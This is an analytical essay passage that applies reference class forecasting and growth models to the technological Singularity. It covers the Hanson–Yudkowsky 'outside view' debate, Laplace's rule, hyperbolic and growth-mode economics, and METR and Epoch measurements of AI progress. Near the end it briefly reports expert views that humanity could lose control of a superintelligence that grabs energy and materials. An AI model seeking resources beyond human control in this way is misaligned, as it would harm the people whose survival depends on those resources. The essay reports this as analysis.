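Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, retells a story about the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who worked with a team on a high-school curriculum for a subject new to Israeli schools. The members guessed that they would need 18 to 30 more months. Someone then asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had fared. He recalled that about 40 percent had given up and the rest had taken seven to ten years. He also thought the current team was slightly below average. They carried on anyway and finished eight years later, and schools rarely used the curriculum.

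People who plan a project picture the steps they intend to take, but seldom the illness or quarrel that will delay them. The record of earlier projects includes such delays, whether or not anyone foresaw them. Flyvbjerg turned this observation into a procedure for engineers. They pick a class of past projects broad enough for statistics but narrow enough to be comparable, find out how those projects went, and place the new one among them. Rail projects, for example, cost on average 44.7 percent more than planners had forecast and carried 51.4 percent fewer passengers. An official who hears that a railway will cost £100 million and carry 10 million people a year would do better to expect about £145 million and 4.9 million people. The British government adopted the method for large transport projects in 2004.

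Batselier and Vanhoucke (2016), in *Practical Application and Empirical Evaluation of Reference Class Forecasting for Project Management*, used data from real projects to compare the method with the usual ones, such as simulating a schedule many times with random delays and extrapolating from the work done so far. Reference classes gave the best forecasts of both cost and time. However, such evidence is scarce despite the method's growing popularity, according to *The accuracy of hybrid estimating approaches*, a case study of an Australian road authority.

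Even for roads and railways, choosing which class of past projects to compare with a new one takes judgement. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) calls it a matter of "both art and science". Servranckx used 52 projects to study how many properties a past project should share with a new one to count as similar. Flyvbjerg also admits that a method built on precedent may miss unprecedented outcomes, and that finding a class is harder for an unfamiliar technology.

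### The exchange of October 2005

In *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, Hanson (2005) asked a mailing list of technology enthusiasts whether they overestimated technical change because they imagined the process that would produce an innovation instead of looking at how long similar innovations had taken. In the same thread, More (2005), who chaired the Extropy Institute, posted a commentary recommending the outside view especially for projects that a company has never attempted. But a project that is new to one company can be familiar to others. A firm entering its first foreign market can learn from the hundreds that have already done so, while no one could learn about superintelligence this way.

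Yudkowsky replied that no past situation was similar enough to the arrival of AI to permit an outside view. He thought the method needed data that was close to independent and identically distributed, like repeated throws of one die, where the same process produces every result and no result affects another. He considered anything looser an analogy, and thought people tended to choose analogies after deciding what the answer ought to be. He didn't offer the inside view as a replacement. He thought anyone who tried to put a date on AI's arrival was "just... plain... screwed". A month later, in *The Proactionary Principle*, Yudkowsky (2005) agreed with Finney that forecasts built from scenarios are prone to many biases.

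Hanson answered that Kahneman and his co-author Dan Lovallo had never required such strict data. He then proposed a reference class for events that supposedly had none, containing every case in which someone predicted an event and said nothing existing was similar to it. Researchers could find out what fraction of those events happened, and how long they took. Even someone who knew nothing else about a new prediction of this kind would then have a useful estimate. With more data, researchers could also allow for other features of the predictions.

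Yudkowsky (2005) replied that this is exactly what a forecaster can't do. He argued that the class of curriculum projects had worked because it was obvious, whereas Hanson had invented his class after the question was raised, when he already had a good idea of what data it would produce. Yudkowsky asked why he hadn't chosen predictions about technology, or predictions by people whose names end in N. There was also no list of instances to look up. Someone would have to decide which predictions counted, and a person defending a thesis would remember the successes or the failures, whichever supported it. Yudkowsky refused to say what makes a class obvious because he expected people to use any criteria to argue for the class they wanted.

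Hanson (2005) quoted Kahneman and Lovallo's warning that people normally treat important problems as unique even when they have information about similar ones. He agreed that dropping cases to get a preferred answer would bias the result. But he held that one can analyze any set of cases statistically, and that the inside view is so often bad that a crude outside view usually improves on it.

Yudkowsky's worry about bias is reasonable, but scientists can reduce the bias by writing down the rule for including cases before they look at any, and by having the cases sorted by people who don't know which result anyone hopes for. Yudkowsky's own standard doesn't remove the bias. Kahneman's expert knew how earlier teams had fared, yet he didn't connect them with his own team until someone asked. Since the subject was new to the schools, his colleagues could have objected that no earlier curriculum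 was really similar.

### A class of predictions

Hanson's class consists of predictions, which need to share only something that the predictors said. A doctor could keep a similar record of patients who tell her that nobody has ever had a pain like theirs. If 95 in 100 have a common illness, she has good reason to expect that the next patient who says this has one too. But the record doesn't show that the patients' illnesses resemble one another, and the next patient may have a new disease.

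In the same way, the success rate of Hanson's class would be a starting point for estimating whether a Singularity will happen, but it would give no information about what the Singularity would be like. A world full of minds that no one could follow might still arrive after many failed predictions, so the success rate could not refute the moderate claim.

Hanson shows that calling an event unique doesn't exempt predictions of it from comparison with earlier predictions. The strong claim is about the Singularity and what follows it, but people make the prediction beforehand, in the ordinary world, so no later change can affect how reliable they are today. If earlier predictors went wrong because they saw what they hoped or feared, or because bold claims attract attention, the people who now predict a Singularity may go wrong for the same reasons.

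It is much less clear how informative the comparison would be. Hanson had in mind someone with no other information, but people who argue about the Singularity have some, such as how capable present machines are. They also have to decide whether to compare the prediction of a Singularity with all predictions of unique events or only with those that included a worked-out mechanism.

### How much depends on the class

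Laplace's rule shows how much this decision can matter. If s out of n past cases succeeded, the rule puts the chance of success in the next case at (s + 1)/(n + 2), as if the record contained one extra success and one extra failure. It assumes that every case has the same unknown chance of success and that, before any results come in, every value of that chance between 0 and 1 is equally likely.

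Suppose a forecaster places the Singularity among 100 prophecies of a new age, none of which came true. Laplace's rule of succession then gives it a probability of 1/102, or about 1 percent. Her colleague places it among 10 major technologies that engineers in the relevant field predicted, 6 of which arrived, and gets 7/12, or about 58 percent. These counts are imaginary, but the two forecasters could agree about every fact and still differ this much, because the estimate depends almost entirely on which class they choose.

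They could average their answers, which would give about 30 percent. If they gave the prophecies nine tenths of the weight, they would get about 7 percent, so they would have to agree on the weights. A proponent might insist that the Singularity belongs to no class. Then s and n are both zero, and the rule gives 1/2 for any start date, even one next week.

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach called this the problem of the reference class in 1949, in a passage quoted in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026). The paper argues that it isn't really a problem because people construct probabilities from models, so no event has a single true probability and different models can be expected to give different ones. If so, neither 1 percent nor 58 percent is the true figure, but that doesn't help an official who must act on one of them.

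*Multitudinous outside views*, a LessWrong post by an experienced forecaster, illustrates the difficulty with the question of how long the North Korean leader Kim Jong Un will live. He belongs to the class of 37-year-old North Korean men, in a country where male life expectancy is 68. Another class is his family, in which his brother died at 46, his father at 70 and his grandfather at 82. Other dictators look more relevant, and dictators of small nuclear powers more relevant still. The most relevant class may be dictators of small nuclear powers who know that Libya's ruler was killed after giving up his weapons programme, but Kim is its only member.

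Each step in this narrowing is sensible, and it ends with a man unlike anyone else. Any event becomes unique if described in enough detail, so lacking an exact precedent doesn't distinguish the Singularity much. Logic alone can't determine where to stop, for the same reason that counting shared features couldn't settle which things are alike. The post concludes that a forecaster needs a model of what causes the outcome before she can choose a class, and it advises using several.

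In 2021 Tom Davidson, then a researcher at the funding organisation Open Philanthropy, estimated when AI might match people at nearly all intellectual work. He used a refined version of Laplace's rule and several reference classes, and deliberately ignored how well the research was going. His central estimate was about an 8 percent chance by 2036, but other choices he found plausible gave from 1 to 18 percent.

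### Reference class tennis

In 2010 a LessWrong contributor called taw applied the outside view to the Singularity. Taw classed belief in it with other beliefs in the coming of a new world, good or evil, and claimed that this large class had a success rate of zero, as did beliefs in almost omnipotent beings. Taw was therefore willing to give the Singularity a very low probability, and challenged readers to find a convincing class in which it looked likely. Taw also asked whether the outside view reliably failed in some situations, and how anyone could recognise them.

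Some readers answered that new worlds had already come, with farming and with the Industrial Revolution. This reply is weaker than it looks, because Taw's class consists of beliefs held in advance, and few people in 1700 expected factories and railways. A better reply is that every first success follows a record of no successes. Nobody had made a sustained, controlled flight in a powered aeroplane until the Wright brothers did on 17 December 1903. If 50 serious attempts had failed before theirs, Laplace's rule would have given them about a 2 percent chance. A sceptic could fairly say that 2 percent was a reasonable figure and that unlikely things sometimes happen. But we can't tell from a record of no successes whether something is impossible or just hasn't happened yet.

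Laplace's rule also never gives zero. Bringing the estimate down to one in a thousand would take 998 independent failures and no successes. If a thousand preachers all took their date from the same book, their predictions would not count as a thousand independent cases.

Yudkowsky called this kind of argument "reference class tennis" in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*. If he had to choose a reference class, he wrote, he would group self-improving AI with the beginning of life and the beginning of human invention, two other great changes in how the world produces complicated designs. Anyone who had expected things to continue much as before would have been badly wrong both times. He expected people to find a matching precedent afterwards whatever happened. If machines rapidly improved themselves, people would compare it to the origin of life, and if nothing happened, to the prophecies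 in the Book of Daniel. He preferred to reason about causes and accept that his predictions would be vague.

Yudkowsky also gave the criterion he had refused to give in 2005, which was that the new case should differ from past cases no more than they differ from one another. In one study, students expected to finish their essays 10 days before the deadline but finished 1 day before it. When asked when they had finished similar work in the past, they correctly answered 1 day before. Yudkowsky compared the new essay to another ball drawn from the same barrel, but he thought predictions about AI were nothing like this.

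A class can pass this test simply by being very mixed. Predictions of the Second Coming, world communism and atomic bombs have so little in common that the prediction of a Singularity is no odder than the rest. But the success rate of such a class, though accurate for the class as a whole, is a poor guide to any one prediction, just as the average height of a group of toddlers and basketball players is a poor guide to any one person's height.

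*In defense of the outside view* sided with taw. It described the outside view as an argument from typicality, and held that even a superficial likeness carries some information and is harder to fake than a long chain of reasoning. For instance, building an AI is a research project, and research projects fail or run late. A commenter replied that this was a reason to doubt particular dates and projects, but not the possibility of greater-than-human AI. Another participant conceded that some reference classes containing the Singularity had success rates above zero.

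The same discussion used the example of Barack Obama, who was then President. Someone who knows only that he is one of 300 million Americans should think it extremely unlikely that he holds the office, but reading one newspaper would be enough to change her mind. A reference class is a starting point, and strong evidence about the particular case can outweigh it. The forecaster who began at 1/102 would reach even odds if she found evidence 101 times as likely to turn up if a Singularity is coming as if it isn't. Her colleague who began at 7/12 already thinks a Singularity is more likely than not.

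Yudkowsky had suggested in an earlier post, *The Weak Inside View*, that a pattern is a safe guide as long as its causes keep working, but he admitted that he could think of no historical case that would test this advice against plain extrapolation. There is better evidence that detailed reasoning about public affairs goes wrong. A commenter on *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* cited the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who found that simple statistical models generally beat experts at forecasting political events, and that experts with a single big theory did especially badly. Hanson claimed less than taw did. In *Parsing The Parable*, written after he had compared the Singularity with earlier jumps in economic growth, he denied that his outside view was the only one or that it overrode every inside view. He thought the two kinds of view were typically about equally valuable.

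Critics later objected to the term "outside view" itself. People had begun to use it for extending a trend, deferring to experts, or dismissing an idea because it sounded like science fiction. These methods may be good or bad, but the experiments on essays and curricula didn't test them, and critics complained that the term gave them credibility based on the success of reference classes. Some wanted forecasters to drop the term and name the method they were using. A commenter on *Multitudinous outside views* objected to the word "the", because it implies that there is only one outside view.

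### What the records contain

No one appears to have published the count that Hanson proposed. The nearest evidence concerns predictions of new technology in general. In 1967, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute think tank listed 100 innovations that they thought very likely by the end of the century. Richard Albright had a panel review the list and reported in 2002 that fewer than half had arrived in time, although about 80 percent of those in computing and communications had. Success rates therefore varied widely by field even within one list, and Kahn and Wiener weren't claiming that their innovations were unlike anything else.

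Individual cases of the kind Hanson wanted are easy to find among both failed and successful predictions. The American preacher William Miller convinced many thousands of people that Christ would return by 1844. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard conceived of a nuclear chain reaction, which no one had observed, while the leading authority on the atom was dismissing talk of atomic power as moonshine. The first atomic bombs exploded twelve years later.

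Turning such cases into a rate is harder, because a researcher must decide what counts as one prediction. Suppose she finds 200 failed prophecies from a single religious tradition, and 10 technological predictions of which 5 came true. Laplace's rule gives 6/212, or about 3 percent, if she counts every prophecy, and 6/13, or about 46 percent, if she counts the tradition as one case. Predictions that everyone will die add another difficulty, because anyone alive to count them would find that they had all failed, even if the danger had been great.

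Forecasts of human-level AI have a record, but no one can score it properly. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that experts can't have a track record of predicting this event, since it is the first of its kind. The review also warns that forecasters who do well on short-term questions may not do well on unprecedented ones. It mentions an analysis, based on limited data, in which forecasters tended to place human-level AI about 15 to 25 years away regardless of when they were asked. The wording of the question also matters. Researchers' median date for the full automation of labour differed by more than 69 years from their median date for machines that could do most professions as well as a typical person.

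Many predictions in such a record are also still open because their dates haven't passed. Out of 100, perhaps 10 have come true, 40 have failed and 50 are open. If the researcher leaves out the open ones, Laplace's rule gives 11/52, or 21 percent. If she counts them as failures, it gives 11/102, or 11 percent. Vinge's 1993 forecast, which ran to 2030, is still open.

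## Whether accelerating change breaks historical comparisons

Proponents of the Singularity have a general argument against relying on any reference class, since its cases all come from the past. They say that change is speeding up, so anyone who judges the next thirty years by the last thirty will expect too little. They argue that this error grows as change speeds up, until the past is no longer useful for forecasting. Whether this follows depends on the kind of acceleration, because only some accelerating quantities are hard to forecast.

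### Two kinds of acceleration

Under exponential growth, a quantity multiplies by the same factor in every period of a given length. For example, an economy that doubles every 15 years grows about tenfold in any 50-year period. On a graph, its past looks flat and its present looks steep. A graph drawn a century earlier would have had the same shape, with the bend at that earlier date, so the bend is no reason to conclude, as people sometimes do, that they live just as the curve takes off.

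Suppose an economy doubles every 15 years, and a forecaster assumes it will add as much output in the next 15 years as it did in the last 15. The last 15 years added half of present output, and the next 15 will add an amount equal to all of it, so her estimate of the increase is too low by a factor of two. The error is the same every time, so once she notices it she can correct it by doubling her estimate. Comparisons with the past therefore work as well as ever under exponential growth, provided they account for the growth rate.

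Hyperbolic growth is more extreme than exponential growth because its percentage rate rises with the quantity itself. The formula is x = x₀/(1 − k·x₀·t), where x₀ is the starting size, t is the time in years and k sets how much the growth rate rises with size. With x₀ = 1 and k = 0.01, the quantity grows at 1 percent a year at size 1 and 2 percent a year at size 2. The first tenfold rise takes 90 years, the next takes 9, and the one after that takes less than 11 months. At year 100 the denominator is zero, so the formula gives no value.

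A quantity that keeps doubling reaches infinity at a finite date if each doubling takes a fixed percentage less time than the one before, however small that percentage is. If each takes 10 percent less time, for example, infinitely many doublings fit into ten times the length of the first.

A forecaster can still learn from the past on a hyperbolic curve. In year 50 of the example, the quantity has grown by 0.67 over the last 25 years and will grow by 2 over the next 25, three times as much. In year 75, she can't compare 25-year periods, because the formula has no value in year 100. But the quantity has grown by 1.33 over the last 12.5 years and will grow by 4 over the next 12.5, again three times as much. The comparison works as long as she shortens the period in proportion to the time left before year 100.

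With this method, she can forecast five years ahead in year 90 but only six months ahead in year 99. Hyperbolic growth would therefore support the weak claim and produce something like Vinge's wall, whereas under exponential growth the prediction horizon would keep receding, as Tyler expects. Neither curve gives any reason to think people would fail to understand what they saw.

### When the formula fails

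For year 150 the formula gives a size of −2, which is impossible for a population or an economy. The formula divides by zero in year 100, so its assumption that growth keeps rising in proportion to size must fail by then. This doesn't show what will happen instead, or that anything remarkable will happen that year.

The physicist and novelist Gregory Benford remarked in the 1998 exchange that "a simple resistive term" would make any singularity non-singular. In the example, multiplying the growth rate by (1 − x/1000) slows growth as the quantity approaches 1,000. The new curve reaches 10 about three months later than the old one. It reaches about 185 at year 100 and 500 half a year later, then levels off just below 1,000. Someone with measurements up to year 90 could hardly tell the two curves apart.

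Benford's term keeps growth finite, but the quantity still grows about a hundredfold in 11 years after taking 90 years to grow tenfold. People living through those 11 years would find most of their usual ways of forecasting useless, even though the formula still worked. Vinge's version of the Singularity requires only this kind of change, and he denied that it implied anything infinite.

Several people have calculated dates by which progress or growth would become infinite. Fisher and Severini (2025) recall in *Making AI Inevitable* that the American historian Henry Adams extrapolated a law of acceleration from the doubling of coal output, and expected progress to become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbola to world population and announced that it would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. David Roodman, who described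 the growth of the world economy as "super-exponential" in an essay for Open Philanthropy, fitted a more careful model in 2020 and got a date of 2047.

World population followed the hyperbola for a while. As David Thorstad notes in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, it rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975. But its growth rate peaked in the 1960s and then fell as people had fewer children, so von Foerster's model failed about half a century before the date on which it predicted an infinite population. That date is now only weeks away, and there are a little over 8 billion people.

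Alexander Chislenko, another of the 1998 commentators, suspected that people choose to extrapolate a quantity when it is growing fastest, which may be shortly before it levels off. They had plotted population until it slowed, then energy use, then expansion into space, and by 1998 they were plotting computer memory and speed. Chislenko recalled working out with his son when the boy would be as tall as a giraffe if he kept doubling his height every five years.

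### Acceleration as a lesson from history

Anyone who believes that change is accelerating has learned it from the past, so she can't also hold that the past is no guide to the future. But a long record of acceleration can show that recent rates of change will be a poor guide. For example, a tenant whose rent has risen by more each year can see from her old bills that she has good reason to expect a bigger increase than last year's. Recent rates will mislead in this way only if the acceleration continues, and in that case we could have predicted something important about the future from the record. If the acceleration doesn't continue, the argument for ignoring the past has a false premise.

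Historical comparisons also depend on the quality of the record. Nobody counted the people alive in the year 1, and historians' estimates differ widely. If there were 200 million then and 450 million in 1500, the population doubled about every 1,280 years. If there were 300 million in the year 1, it doubled about every 2,560 years. Raising that one estimate by half therefore halves the growth rate for fifteen centuries, which changes any acceleration claimed between that period and the ones before and after it.

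The case for hyperbolic growth rests on a proposed mechanism as well as fitted curves. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer argued that more people have more ideas, and better ideas let the land feed more people, so population grows faster as it gets larger. He tested this on regions that rising seas had cut off from one another at the end of the last ice age. By about 1500, the larger the region, the more advanced its technology was. Europe, Asia and Africa together ranked first, followed by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. The people of Flinders Island, which is smaller still, had died out.

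The mechanism also suggests why the acceleration stopped. Once people stop having more children as they get richer, better ideas no longer produce more thinkers. According to Open Philanthropy's figures, the world economy took 19 years to double from 2000 to 2019, somewhat longer than the 15 years that economists often give for the later twentieth century, whereas hyperbolic growth would have shortened the doubling time. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* finds it unclear whether forecasters should give more weight to the long record of acceleration or to the recent slowdown, and notes that the limits on human reproduction might not matter if machines could replace human labour. A proponent would say that machines able to have ideas would restore Kremer's loop.

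### Earlier breaks as a comparison class

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (1998) instead proposed that this history is a series of very long periods of steady exponential economic growth, which he called modes, with a short break before each much faster mode. He extended economist Brad DeLong's estimates of world output, derived mostly from population figures, back two million years.

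Hanson modelled the data as a sum of several exponential curves, but he preferred a model that combines an old mode of size x with a new mode of size y as (xᵃ + yᵃ)^(1/a). When a is 1, this is the ordinary sum. When a is very large, it nearly equals the larger mode, so the economy switches abruptly from one to the other. The best fit had a = 2.4 for the change from hunting to farming, which competed for the same land and labour, and a = 0.094 for the much more gradual change from farming to industry.

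| Mode | Doubling time, simple sum | Doubling time, Hanson's preferred fit |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 224,000 years |
| Farming | 860 years | 909 years |
| Unnamed transition | 58 years | none |
| Industry | 15 years | 6.3 years |

In Hanson's preferred fit, farming made the economy grow about 250 times as fast as before, and industry made it grow about 140 times as fast as farming had. If another break multiplied the growth rate by a similar factor, the economy would double every one to two and a half weeks. Hanson also tried a single hyperbola, which went to infinity in 2004 and had an average error of 10 percent, against less than 2 percent for either growth-mode fit. The comparison slightly favors the growth-mode fits because a hyperbola has far fewer parameters to adjust.

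If Hanson is right, acceleration doesn't rule out historical comparison, because a Singularity that suddenly multiplied the growth rate would have at least two precedents. But while we can learn how farming economies grow from thousands of years of farming, we have only two breaks between modes of human economic growth to study, and Hanson's data on the two million years of hunting before 10,000 BC come from just two population estimates.

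The conclusions also depend on the method. From the simple sum, Hanson calculated that the next doubling time might be between about 18 days and 4 years. He tested both fits using only data up to 1900. Output actually grew 37-fold over the twentieth century. The simple sum predicted 35-fold growth, while the fit he preferred predicted 22-fold, mainly because it placed the change to industry forty years too late. In the May 2000 draft, he found it hard to escape the conclusion that a very dramatic change was likely within a century, but in the summary of a later version he wrote only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode with a doubling time of days.

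He returned to the argument in 2008 in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*. He wrote that each past break had made growth 60 to 250 times as fast, and he expected another to cut the doubling time from 15 years to between a week and a month. (Dividing 15 years by 60 and by 250 actually gives three months and three weeks.) He also tried to date the next break. The economy had doubled about nine times under hunting, seven times under farming, and ten times under industry by 2008, so the next break was already overdue. If the industrial era lasted sixteen doublings, as the growth of animal brains did before humans, the break would come by about 2075.

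Vinge would answer that neither farming nor industry involved minds greater than human, so these precedents lack the feature he considered decisive. But Hanson's account of how the next break might happen doesn't require greater minds either. He imagined researchers copying human brains in detail onto computers. Factories could produce such workers far faster than parents can raise children, so he thought machines only as capable as people would be enough to start very rapid growth. An economy could then double every few weeks while consisting entirely of minds that people could understand, at least individually. Such growth would be an extreme case of the weak claim, but it wouldn't support the moderate one.

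### Whether faster thought means faster change

Vinge based his case for acceleration on how fast minds can test ideas. In a September 1998 message, Hanson took this to mean that progress speeds up as the processors involved get faster, and he gave two facts against it. From a hundred thousand years ago until about a century ago, progress became much faster although human brain cells did not. In the century since, processors became enormously faster, but the growth rate of world output did not increase much.

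A defender of Vinge's idea can argue that growth stayed slow during a century of fast computers because people were still doing some indispensable part of the work. Suppose that computers can do nine tenths of the work in a project and people must do the rest. If the computers become a thousand times faster, the project goes only about ten times faster, because the people's share takes as long as before. If machines then took over that share and did it at the same speed, the project would suddenly go a thousand times faster than it did originally.

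The argument about machines that improve themselves also depends on how gains in speed compare with the difficulty of further improvements. In his earlier commentary, Hanson described a common picture of an engineer that makes itself 1 percent smarter and then does everything, including the next improvement, 1 percent faster. If the first improvement takes a month and later ones are no harder, infinitely many fit into 101 months. But if each improvement is 1 percent harder than the last, every one takes a month, and the result is ordinary exponential growth. If each is 2 percent harder, progress keeps slowing. Hanson thought experience suggested that improvements get harder, since computers had made engineers much more productive for decades without speeding up Moore's law.

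Max More accepted in 1998 that machines would eventually exceed human intelligence, but doubted that the world would change overnight when they did. A superintelligence would still have to wait for experimental results, raise money and work with companies and people, most of them slower than itself. Businesses had used computers for decades before anyone could see a clear gain in productivity, because they had to reorganise their work first. "I expect a Surge, not a Singularity," he wrote. He expected this surge to be faster than anything in history, but without a sharp break.

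Thorstad adds evidence that good ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s American regulators approved more than 40 new drugs for every billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, and in the 2000s they approved fewer than one. Between 1971 and 2014, the semiconductor industry kept Moore's law going only by spending far more on research, whose productivity fell eighteenfold. Thorstad argues that the difficulty lies in the problems, not the researchers, so machines would face it too. A proponent may reply that a machine that could copy itself cheaply would add researchers as fast as the problems grew harder, as the semiconductor industry did on a much smaller scale. Physical limits and scarce materials would eventually stop this, but we can't tell from that how far it could go first.

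Thorstad also argues that intelligence seems to grow much more slowly than computing power. The number of transistors on the best chips grew from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, weather prediction and several other fields, exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in performance.

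These results depend on the units, however. On the Elo scale for chess, every 400 points multiplies the odds of scoring by ten. If a program gains 50 points every year, its rating rises linearly, but its odds against a fixed opponent grow exponentially, by about a third a year. Both descriptions are correct, so anyone who says that intelligence is accelerating, or that it isn't, has to choose a scale and explain why equal steps on it are equal in some way that matters. Thorstad asks proponents to do this for their claims of explosive growth, and claims of linear growth need the same justification.

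These objections make a long hyperbolic rise look unlikely or poorly supported. Thorstad says he isn't calling it physically impossible, and he gives no reason to think the idea of a Singularity is incoherent.

### Rival readings of the same history

Fisher and Severini argue that people who disagree about the future of AI mostly disagree about history. The people they call transformationalists expect technology to keep speeding up, while sceptics doubt this for many different reasons. The long quarrel between Kurzweil and Theodore Modis, a specialist in forecasting technology, is an example. Both accept that the spread of a single technology follows an S-curve, which rises slowly, then quickly, and then levels off. Kurzweil holds that each technology is replaced by one with a steeper curve, so the whole series grows exponentially. Modis thinks the whole series is itself an S-curve and that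 we are somewhere near its middle. Kurzweil replied that they differ only about how long the levelling off will take.

As with Benford's resistive term, the two curves look almost the same until well past the middle, so past data may not be enough to tell them apart. But Fisher and Severini's own account suggests that evidence sometimes can. In 2005 Modis fitted an S-curve to the spread of the internet and predicted that the share of people using it would level off at around 72 percent. In the United States it has since reached about 92 percent. He had warned that his forecast was only notional, but it gave a figure that turned out to be wrong.

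Fisher and Severini reduce the possible futures to a race between innovations and the bottlenecks that slow them. If bottlenecks multiply faster, the world stagnates. If the two keep pace, growth stays steady. If innovations multiply faster, each makes the next one cheaper and a Singularity follows. Fisher and Severini don't claim to know which will happen, but they put a heavy burden of proof on anyone who says a Singularity is inevitable. Their scheme depends on being able to describe all three futures in the same economic terms.

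The dispute is now about whether AI is a "normal" technology. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor propose treating AI as a technology like electricity or the internet, both of which changed the world profoundly. They complain that utopian and dystopian visions alike treat AI as "akin to a separate species" (quoted in Berkman Klein Center, 2025). An essay published by O'Reilly welcomed their view as an alternative to the idea that AI is unprecedented and leads to a singularity beyond which everything is different.

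In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan distinguished four stages of technological change: the invention of a method, the development of products that use it, their early adoption, and the slower adaptation of society. A new language model belongs to the first stage, and a program that helps people write code belongs to the second. Rapid progress in inventing models may therefore be a poor guide to how soon the economy will change. Electricity is the usual precedent. Factories could buy electric motors in the 1880s, but most of the gain in productivity came in the 1920s, after owners had rebuilt their factories to suit the motors.

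*AI as Normal Technology* also calls superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized". This is close to the charge against the strong claim, but Narayanan and Kapoor are criticizing the idea that minds fall on a single scale of intelligence, which Chilson and Schwitzgebel also doubt. Narayanan and Kapoor think what matters is power over the world, which people have always increased with tools. But superintelligence can be defined without such a scale, as outdoing people in nearly every field.

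In their 2025 reply, *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, Scott Alexander and colleagues argued that people were already adopting AI much faster than the comparison with older technologies suggests, even in cautious professions such as medicine and law. Another answer is that a sufficiently capable AI could do much of the work of adaptation, whereas an electric motor could not redesign the factory around itself. Both sides still draw on history, one by comparing AI with electricity and the other by asking whether AI shares the features that slowed the adoption of electricity.

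Even people who expect the greatest changes use familiar ideas to describe them. *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues) sorts experts by whether they expect the first owner of superintelligence to dominate the world, humanity to lose control and probably die out, or AI to take over human jobs without overturning economics and politics. Those who expect extinction think it is impossible to predict precisely what an uncontrolled superintelligence would do, but they still predict that it would seek energy and materials and use so much that too little would be left for people.

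### What recent measurements show

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures a system's "time horizon", which is the length of task, timed by how long skilled people take, that the system completes half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gave 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. METR later corrected a fault that had raised the figures for recent systems by up to about a fifth. In the January figures, the time horizon had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, but every 89 days since the start of 2024. Later estimates from other groups put the doubling time nearer four months. Amadori and colleagues, relying on an older measurement, still gave seven months.

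Hyperbolic growth would shorten the doubling time, but the observed doubling time is shortening much too slowly for the simple hyperbola. If the first doubling after GPT-4 had taken seven months and each later one had taken half as long as the one before, the time horizon would have become infinite within 14 months. Instead, it doubled about six times in 29 months. The figures could fit a doubling time that shrinks more slowly, or a single change of pace around 2024 followed by steady exponential growth.

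The Capabilities Index, in which the research institute Epoch AI combines many tests into one score, looks more like a single speed-up followed by a roughly steady rise. Epoch found that the best score rose about 90 percent faster after April 2024 than before, at about 15 points a year. An update in September 2026 put the rate since September 2024 at about 14 points a year. But as with chess ratings, the index's makers chose its units, so a steady rise in points need not mean steady progress in anything else.

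If AI systems were already speeding up their own development as an intelligence explosion requires, the index should be bending upwards. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its model Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. But the company used its own models to make these ratings, and machines may lead more of the research without the research as a whole going faster. Kremer's loop requires both the machines' share and the overall speed to rise.

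Forecasters have erred in both directions. In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research within a few years. They later estimated that progress on its measurable forecasts for 2025 had been roughly two thirds as fast as predicted. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and people with good forecasting records, said in 2026 that recent test results suggested its median expert was substantially underestimating progress. In June of that year, its median expert expected artificial general intelligence in 2050, assuming it arrives this century, under a demanding definition that covers nearly all mental work.

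The experts made the error we would expect if the argument from acceleration were right, while *AI 2027* made the error that critics of that argument expect. People could later check both sets of forecasts, which covered a period when AI was changing about as fast as any technology ever has. This is evidence against the idea that acceleration has already made forecasting impossible.

These measurements all come from before a Singularity, so they are not evidence about the world after one. METR's scale, which measures tasks in human working hours, may also stop working at about the point where the Singularity is supposed to begin. METR already considers its results above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few tasks of that length, but it can deal with this by adding longer tasks. That would not work for a task that no person or group could complete in any length of time, because there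 would be no human completion time to measure, even if people could describe what the machine had done.
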